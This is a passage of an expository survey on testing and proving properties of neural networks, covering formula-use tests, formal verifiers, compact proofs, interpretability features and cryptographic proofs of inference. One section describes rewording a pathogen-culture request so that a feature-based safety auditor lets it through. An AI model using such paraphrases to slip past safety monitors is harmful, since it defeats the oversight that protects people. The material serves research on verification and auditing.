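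Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they answered the second story directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to write a formula from the first story and apply it to the second, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Testing with direct questions alone would have missed this considerable difference between the models.

The next test used much larger numbers in the second story, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 problems. It applied the formula correctly in 181 of these with the original numbers, but in only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still wrote the correct formula more than 85 per cent of the time, but its final answers were correct only 2.3 per cent of the time.

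Much of this decline probably comes from arithmetic errors. The models had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored about the same on the large numbers whether it had to use a formula (43.5 per cent) or not (45.3 per cent). The results show that a correct formula is poor evidence that a model will calculate correctly with it, but they don't show that the models misunderstood their formulas.

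Correct answers can also be poor evidence that a model applied a rule. Barman and colleagues gave some models a written procedure for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. On sums of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave the right answer 90 times out of 100, but its recorded steps were right in only 24 of those 90 cases. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a zero for every digit of the result and ended with a record that implied 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

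### When a finite set of tests is enough

A finite number of tests can sometimes establish what a machine will do on infinitely many inputs. Engineers use this in conformance testing, which checks whether a machine behaves like a specified finite-state machine. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and at each step its current state and the input determine its output and next state.

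A machine that adds binary numbers one column at a time, starting from the right, needs only two states, one for when it is carrying a 1 and one for when it isn't. Suppose we test another machine that always starts in the same state and has at most four states. A standard result is that if this machine ever differs from the correct adder, it does so on some input of at most 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 columns. Each column contains one of four pairs of digits, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 inputs of five columns. If the machine passes all of them, it adds numbers of any length correctly.

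The guarantee depends on the machine having at most four states. If it might have ten, we need 11 columns and about 4.2 million tests. If it might have 30, we need nearly five billion billion tests. A machine with extra states could count the columns and start making mistakes only when the count reaches some large number, as quus does at 57. A network with 100 units that each switch on or off could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a tester can't use this method without knowing much more about how the network works.

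Some tasks, such as reversing a list of any length, also need a memory that grows with the input. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) shows that finite tests can still be enough for such tasks, depending on which information the learner uses to decide what to do.

Two learners can reverse a string of symbols in different ways. One stores each symbol with its position, such as "position 12", and looks the positions up in reverse order. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, position 41 never appeared in training. The other has a counter that goes up by one for each symbol it reads and down by one for each symbol it outputs. Before each output, it retrieves what it recorded when the counter last had the same value. The counter can reach any height, but the learner only uses whether two values are the same.

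He and Wu call a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position, a "coordinate". They call a fact about whether two things are the same a "coincidence". They prove two results:

- Suppose a learner's answers depend on a coordinate. For any size N, there is a twin that behaves identically on every input up to size N and answers differently on some longer one. To construct it, we change the learner's answers only where the coordinate has a value that never occurs in the shorter inputs.
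- Suppose a learner uses only coincidences, the current symbol, and states and records from finite sets. Then it can meet only finitely many situations, so there are only finitely many rules it could be following. Every wrong rule fails on some input of finite size. If we test all inputs up to the largest of these sizes, a learner that passes is correct on every input its memory can hold.

The first result applies to ordinary transformers because they use token positions or the distances between tokens. It shows that tests up to a given length can't rule out failure beyond that length, but it doesn't show that training will produce a network that fails.

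The procedure with the counter has only eight situations, and strings of up to two symbols can produce all of them. He and Wu found that adding binary numbers requires inputs of up to nine symbols. A learner that follows the procedure exactly up to these lengths will keep following it on longer inputs. But following it exactly includes how the learner moves its counters and what it records, which a tester who sees only the answers can't check. That tester may need to try much longer inputs. How much longer depends on the learner's spare internal states, because it could use them to count symbols and change its behaviour after a certain number.

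He and Wu observed something like quus in machines that combined such counters with a trained network. After training on sums of up to ten symbols, three machines were at least 99 per cent accurate at the longer trained lengths. When given 256 pairs of 100-digit binary numbers, none got a single sum completely right. They got between 4 and 11 per cent of the last four digits wrong, but between 37 and 49 per cent of the digits beyond the twentieth, which is close to guessing.

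Training on longer examples mostly removed this problem. Machines trained on sums of up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2 per cent of the 100-digit sums completely right. Longer examples did not guarantee accuracy, however, as one of the three machines trained on sums of up to 40 symbols got only 70.7 per cent right. Reversing strings required much shorter training examples. After training on strings of at most five symbols, all three machines reversed a string of a million symbols without error once the researchers had given them larger counters.

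He and Wu also found a way to look for such problems without long inputs. They gave some machines an extra signal, a coordinate, that showed the number of steps so far. After training, they tested these machines on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols but set the signal to the step numbers of a 500-symbol input. Machines trained to reverse strings changed almost none of their answers, and they were perfect on strings of 500 symbols. Machines trained on modular arithmetic changed between 33 and 55 per cent of their answers, and they were between 29 and 67 per cent accurate at length 500.

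This is the most useful reply to the sceptic about quus, because with it researchers can test what the network's answers depend on now instead of guessing what it will do later. He and Wu could do the experiment because they had added the signal themselves. In a language model, researchers would first have to find every quantity that grows with the input and affects the answer.

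## What can be proved about a trained network?

Tests can reveal what a network's answers depend on, but only for the inputs somebody tries. A proof can cover every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. This is possible in principle because the weights are fixed and every operation follows a known rule.

Formally verifying a network requires a set of inputs and a property that their outputs should have. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the task as a search for an input in the set whose output is unsafe. A program called a verifier proves that no such input exists, finds one, or runs out of time. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

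The property researchers study most is local robustness. They take a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and ask whether the classifier gives the same label to every picture whose pixel values differ only slightly from the original. A proof covers only this small set of pictures.

### Bounds that are true but too wide

A tiny network shows why such proofs are difficult. It has one input, x, and two identical units, h₁ and h₂, which output x, or 0 if x is negative. The network's output is y = h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.1 when x is between 0 and 1.

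The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values that each number could have. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim, even though it is true, because the calculation ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are always equal. The method is still sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim.

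We can narrow the bounds by splitting the range of x into pieces and treating each piece separately.

| Pieces | Bounds on y in each piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Ten pieces are enough for the proof. But if we cut each input's range into ten, a network with five inputs would need 10⁵ boxes. A network that takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so it would need 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

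Another remedy is to keep track of how the numbers are related. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common way to do this, using zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. In the example, we write x as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Both units then equal 0.5 + 0.5ε, so their difference is exactly 0.

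This works because neither unit replaces a negative number with zero. If x can range from −1 to 1, each unit's output follows a bent line. A zonotope can only enclose that line between two straight ones, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Within that strip, the two outputs could then lie at different heights, so the bounds on y widen to −0.5 and 0.5.

Splitting by cases removes the remaining slack. Both units equal x when x is at least 0, and both are 0 when x is negative, so the difference is always 0. This proof needs only two cases, but n units that might each be on either side of their bend can produce up to 2ⁿ, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, then split into cases only where those bounds don't settle the question.

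### Logic puzzles disguised as networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities to networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. They also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

A trained network can be hard to verify because it can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". A unit that computes c − a − b, with negative totals replaced by zero, outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. If the network adds up one such unit for every condition, the total is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. To prove that the total can never be 0, a verifier has to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

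A problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard in typical cases. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables and extra units that rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools that took part in 2026 solved all of them.

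### What verifiers can do now

The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions in less than two minutes each.

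| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers (small pictures) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The smallest transformers were much harder than the largest network, VGG-16, partly because attention multiplies activations by one another, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the transformer benchmark left out the easy questions and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest, while the VGG-16 benchmark allowed an average of 20 minutes per question.

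Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One network for small pictures was right on 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in the pixel values would make the network wrong. A version trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2 per cent of ordinary pictures and provably robust on 35.5 per cent.

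Any such proof relies on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answers and settle disagreements between tools by checking whether the claimed counterexample works, so they may miss a false proof that no other tool contradicts. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, but hardly any of those questions have counterexamples, so they are a poor test of soundness.

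Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. This record is encouraging but doesn't prove its code is correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output their proofs. A small checker, like the core of Coq, could then confirm each proof, so nobody would have to trust the verifier.

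### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most of these proofs concern a small region of inputs. Running a model on every possible input would prove how accurate it is overall, but that proof is usually far too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by using an explanation of how the model works.

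Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, on a task called Max-of-K. The model receives K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. With K = 4 there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. When run on every input, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

Each model has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 50, 48, 47, 30, the number 50 therefore gets about 90 per cent of the attention, and the model outputs 50.

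Because the head averages what it copies, a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is right on every sequence made from them. This reduces the cases to check from roughly 64⁴ to 64³ and, with some further savings, cuts the computation by a factor of about four million.

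They wrote 102 proof strategies in all. A hundred of them use more of the explanation to avoid checking even 64³ cases.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping the terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

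The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less. The bound in the last row is loose for the same reason as the bound for the network with two identical units. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and z − y, where y is between 0 and 1 and z is between −0.01 and 0.01. The score equals z, so it never falls below −0.01. A proof that bounds each part separately gets minimums of 0 and −1.01, so it guarantees only that the score is at least −1.01. Moving the −y into the first part avoids this because the y terms cancel. Gross and colleagues could regroup terms because they knew which inputs hardly affect each part of the model.

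Small errors were a harder problem. The pattern of attention in these models is very simple, with one component about 620 times as large as the next. Even so, when a proof kept only the main component of each matrix that produces the pattern and put a limit on the rest, that limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, because the proof had to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 0.1, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for a sum of 1.

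Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in larger models, which multiply many more matrices. They suggest researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens rather than about the worst case.

Researchers can also use compact proofs to grade explanations, because a good bound shows that an explanation accounts for most of a model's success. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate simplification of the attention pattern gave tighter bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising because it accounts for several virtues of a good explanation at once. In late 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to the task for which two teams had published contradictory explanations. Neither earlier explanation led to a useful bound. With their own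 explanation, which partly unified the two, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the models they trained on one version of the task, in about a third of the time it would take to run every input.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing its outputs with the whole network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check circuits on every input in a neighbourhood. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the network, gave both the same input, and tested whether the verifier could prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

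In four sets of small image networks, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. All the verified circuits did, because verification guarantees this. The verified circuits were only slightly larger (an average of 19 components instead of 16 in one set), but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

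Results also depend on the values given to the removed components, which researchers often set to zero or to their averages. When Hadad and colleagues allowed any values the network could produce for nearby inputs, only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found by the usual methods still matched the network.

Even a verified circuit may be only one of several that match the network, as with the tiny XOR networks described earlier. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network combines several signals by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. Two circuits with no parts in common match this network. One contains only the signal x₂. The other contains the signals x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which combine to give x₂, and neither signal can be removed.

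### How far can a readable stand-in drift?

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train an interpretable replacement network to reproduce the activations in one layer, or the output of one part of it. The replacement has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, then use the labels to interpret what the model is doing.

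*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how a small change of wording can mislead a safety auditor who relies on a model's strongest features. In its example, the strongest features for a request about growing a culture concern pathogens. When the request is reworded slightly without changing its meaning, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

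Researchers tested how stable features are under paraphrase in five families of open models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after the wording changed. In one replacement network for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing a single word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the original features among the strongest 20 in the worst layer. When another model rephrased the sentence, about two remained. Some replacement networks did much better with a single synonym, including another one for GPT-2, which kept about 16.

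Stable features are not enough, because a replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor. Ladner and Althoff therefore also asked how far the replacement can drift from what it is meant to reproduce. They call the replacement δ-equivalent if no activation differs by more than δ for any point in a given set. An attack that searches for large differences gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, and a verifier proves an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, so the growing drift is real and not just the result of a loose upper bound.

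Ladner and Althoff then retrained a replacement network for GPT-2's sixth layer, using the verifier's bounds as part of the loss. The certified limit on the drift fell by about 90 per cent, and the number of active features fell by 81 per cent, to about 14. Yet only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive every change in the set.

The model is probably part of the reason. GPT-2's next-token prediction changes for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases, and if the computation changes, a faithful account of it should change too. With a fragile model, stable features could be a sign that the replacement is wrong, though an auditor might prefer them. Even a faithful replacement might lack a feature for the danger the auditor is looking for.

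These certificates don't cover every paraphrase of a sentence. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample paraphrases and enclosed the resulting activations at each layer. An untried paraphrase might produce activations outside those enclosures. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block of layers at a time and proving that everything one block can output lies within the set already verified for the next. At the sixth layer of the retrained network, the verified set is still about five times too small for this.

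*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach to attention, extending findings about single inputs to guarantees for small neighbourhoods around those inputs. It reports certificates for GPT-2's first two layers. These methods all differ from the statistical certificates for mechanisms described earlier, which allow a small chance of error but don't require bounds on the network's arithmetic.

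### Proofs about numbers the machine does not use

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. If a program then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, although subtracting first would have given 1. The order of additions can differ between chips and software libraries, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs.

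Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can invalidate a proof about a network. They took networks that a verifier had declared robust around certain pictures and found altered pictures, within the permitted range, that the networks misclassified when run. They also built a network whose weights exploited rounding errors to make another verifier give wrong results.

The competition's organisers have struggled with the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a constraint. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points but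 can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases for every implementation.

This gap is easier to close than the others. Engineers can prove a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on ordinary processors. But the proof then depends on assumptions about the hardware and software that will run the network.

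### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier can only check a property written as a formula. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write one about distances, speeds and turns. Nobody has a formula for "harmless advice", so researchers prove a different property and hope it is close enough to harmlessness.

One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows how much of a goal can be lost when it is turned into a property that a verifier can check. It uses two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot is human and the other about medical questions. Its designers wanted small classifiers that recognise the relevant sentences however a user words them. They generated paraphrases of each sentence by changing letters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it. Another network turned each paraphrase into a point with 30 coordinates, and the designers drew the smallest box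 around these points. The verifier then had to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, the network that turns sentences into numbers, or the chatbot that the classifier is supposed to protect.

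The formulas for pictures are also substitutes. One replaces "looks the same to a person" with "no pixel changes by more than 2 steps out of 255", which leaves out slightly tilted pictures. Another benchmark attaches a second network that generates slanted handwritten digits. This covers a more realistic kind of change, but only as far as the second network imitates it correctly.

Even with a perfect formula, the number of possible texts would be a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run a language model may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier therefore has to use the model's structure or restrict the inputs to a set with a compact description. According to the paper, training a model so that its output can change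 only slowly with its input wouldn't help much either. The limits for successive layers multiply into an overall limit that is far too loose, and such a model couldn't switch its attention sharply from one token to another, as step-by-step procedures require.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base trust in powerful AI on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. A large model could also design a small controller for the verifier to check, which would avoid the need to prove anything about the large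 model's weights.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson replied that a proof applies only to the world model rather than the world itself. To prove that a machine will never produce a dangerous stretch of DNA, for instance, one would have to know what every sequence does in a human body, and better verifiers would not supply that knowledge.

The competition now includes a benchmark that contains every part of the scheme on a small scale. One network steers a simulated drone, and a second serves as the world model, predicting how the drone moves. The specification uses a quantity that measures how far the drone is from a stable position. The verifier has to prove that this quantity always decreases, like the quantity Turing used to show that a program halts. Two tools settled all 80 questions, proving the property in 68 cases and refuting it in 12.

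This answers the claim that the scheme can't work at all, but it also illustrates Dickson's objection. The designers trained the second network to approximate a drone's motion in two dimensions, so the proofs hold for the approximation. Because the drone's state is only six numbers, engineers can fly a real drone, measure how far it departs from the prediction, and repeat the proof with a suitable margin. A world model for medical advice would have to predict what patients do after reading the advice and how their bodies respond, and nobody knows how large a margin the proof would need.

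## How can an outsider know which computation was run?

A proof about a network helps the users of a hosted service only if the service runs that network. Users get back only text. As Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026), they can't tell which model wrote it, whether the company stored the weights less precisely than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, or whether it picked tokens with the randomness it promised. Someone other than the developer may be cheating. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

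Reading the output is a poor way to detect a substitution. Solberg compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that used 8-bit numbers, and the most likely next token was the same at 95.5 per cent of positions in a standard collection of texts.

### Why a rerun may not match

If the weights are public, an outsider could run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers. Always taking the most probable token removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, but even then, hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt.

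Part of the reason is the same rounding that can invalidate a proof about a network, because it makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, for example:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

The order changes from one run to the next because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and its software divides up the work differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the many parallel cores of a graphics chip (GPU) may finish in any order. When the company multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical.

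Suppose the server has to compute 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ + 1, which is exactly 2. When there are many requests, one core may do the whole sum from left to right and get 1. When there are few, the software may split the sum between two cores to keep both busy. One core adds 10¹⁶ and 1, and the other adds −10¹⁶ and 1. Both lose the 1 to rounding, so the total is 0.

The differences in a real model are usually tiny. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a small difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may change too. So a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines recommends software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this makes it slower. A different chip or software version could still give a different result, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of cheating.

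### Trusted chips, repeated runs and fingerprints

Some chips can perform attestation, which means they measure the software loaded on a server and sign the result so that a user can compare it with a published value. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs outlined a scheme in 2025 in which a server receives decryption keys only if the measurements from every stage of its start-up match the expected values. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the chip. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chip is meant to protect against, which is a serious gap if the user suspects the owner of the data center of cheating.

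Several parties can also run the model. If two disagree, a referee can repeatedly halve the disputed stretch to find the first step where their records differ. For a million steps this takes about 20 comparisons, and the referee then redoes only one step. Solberg notes that such schemes need at least one honest party who has the weights, and a computation that gives exactly the same result every time it is run.

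A fingerprint of a computation can be checked without requiring an exact match. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider attaches a compressed record of the model's activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker who has the weights recomputes the activations and tests whether they are close enough to the record. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the checker can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. MATS, a research training programme, lists a similar method, Activation-DiFR, that almost perfectly detected a switch to 4-bit numbers from two output tokens.

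These results cover only the substitutions the researchers tried. A provider who knows the method could look for a computation that is cheaper to run and still has an acceptable fingerprint. Outsiders also can't do the check themselves if the weights are secret.

| Evidence | What the outsider has to assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has tampered with the chip | Suitable chips and a controlled start-up |
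| Repeated runs | One honest party has the weights, and honest runs match exactly | At least one more run |
| Fingerprints | The checker has the weights, and the cheat is of a kind the test detects | One fast pass through the model |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography is secure and the checking program is correct | Dozens of times the work of producing the answer |

### How a cryptographic proof works

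The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short string computed from the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that produce the same string. The provider can later "open" the commitment by revealing a value computed from the weights and proving that it matches the committed weights.

For each answer, the provider also commits to the activations. The proof system treats every layer as a set of equations that the weights and activations must satisfy. Additions and multiplications can be written directly as equations. For other operations, such as exponentials, the provider has to show that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

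A layer can have millions of equations, so the verifier multiplies each by a random number and adds them up. If one equation is false, the combined equation is almost certainly false too, because only a few choices of random numbers make the errors cancel. The combined equation is a claim about one long sum of products, which the verifier can check with a 1992 method called the sumcheck protocol.

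Suppose the activations are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, so the sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The check has three steps:

1. The line 2 + x passes through the activations, with the value 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The line 4 + x does the same for the weights. The provider multiplies the lines and sends the result, x² + 6x + 8.
2. The verifier confirms that this formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
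3. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, where the formula gives 168. The provider opens the commitments to show that the lines have the values 12 and 14 there, and 12 × 14 is indeed 168.

A provider who claims that the sum is 24 must send a different formula, such as x² + 7x + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. At x = 10 it gives 178, so the check fails. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, and the verifier chooses from an enormous number of values. The verifier must choose x after the provider sends the formula, because a provider who knew x in advance could design a false formula that passes.

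For longer lists, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 5,120 products takes 13 rounds. The verifier never repeats the sum or needs all the weights. In practice, software computes x from everything the provider has already sent, so that anyone can check the proof later. The provider could keep changing its data to look for an x that lets a false proof pass, but in Solberg's system, Sable, each attempt has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of success under standard assumptions.

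### Why the sums must not wrap around

Equations like these have to hold exactly, which is difficult with floating-point numbers. Sable therefore proves that the output came from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and rounds by fixed rules. The proof also covers how the model picks tokens and when it stops, so the provider can't cut an answer short. The random choices depend on a number the user supplies.

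For speed, Sable works with remainders after division by the prime number p = 2,130,706,433, which is a little under 2³¹. But an equation can hold for remainders and be false for the numbers themselves. Suppose a provider working modulo 7 wants to prove that half of 5, rounded down, is 2. The provider shows that 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, and the verifier checks that the last number is 0 or 1. But 2 × 6 + 0 is 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, so the provider could "prove" that half of 5 is 6. The verifier can prevent this by also requiring the result to be no more than 2. The right-hand side is then at most 5, which is less than 7, so the equation must also hold for the numbers themselves.

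Sable has bounds like this for every operation. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, about a quarter of p. Solberg tested one of the bounds by constructing a false proof that exploited wrapping. The verifier rejected the proof, but accepted it once Solberg removed the bound. The count of table lookups can also wrap around. A proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 720 billion lookups, and p copies of the same false lookup would count as zero. Sable therefore checks lookups in groups of at most 2³⁰.

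Converting the model to whole numbers makes it less accurate. The converted Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. It scores 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. The proof is about the converted model, so the provider has to serve that model to its users.

### What proofs cost now

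Sable produced the proofs in the table on one GPU and checked them on one core of an ordinary processor. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 93 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | 40 seconds |
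| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion (3.3 billion per token) | 4,096 | 85 seconds | 20 seconds |

Proving the Qwen2.5-32B answers took 41 to 50 times as long as producing them with Solberg's own software, and cost about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. Per parameter and token, Sable on Qwen2.5-32B is 40 to 64 times faster than that, partly because it used a faster chip.

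Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve proved a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use.

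By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text so far, and it doesn't cover random sampling. A Sable proof covers the whole reply but reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, so a company with a closed model could use it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from models as companies serve them, with floating-point numbers, batching and random sampling, which would avoid the accuracy lost by converting the model. Its proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

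### Proving only some of the layers

A provider can save work by proving a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run into chunks of about half a layer each. The provider commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks and only then learns which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

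Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, which make 163 chunks of computation. Lim and Yong proved that five chunks were computed correctly: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a large server without using a GPU. Verifying the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. But if one of the 161 chunks between the first and last is computed incorrectly, a random sample of three will include it only 1.9 per cent of the time.

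In an idealised case, a provider falsifies one of 80 layers and an auditor checks 8 at random. The auditor catches the cheat in a single answer with probability p = 8/80, or 10 per cent. If the provider does the same in k answers and the auditor draws a new sample for each, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a provider cheats on 50 answers and each has a 10 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one cheat is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. Sampling works well against a provider that routinely saves money by skipping part of the model. It gives little protection to someone who relies on one important answer, since a single cheat goes undetected nine times out of ten. Lim and Yong also reduce the work of proving by handling twelve requests together, but those requests share one sample, so they count as one chance to catch the provider instead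 of twelve.

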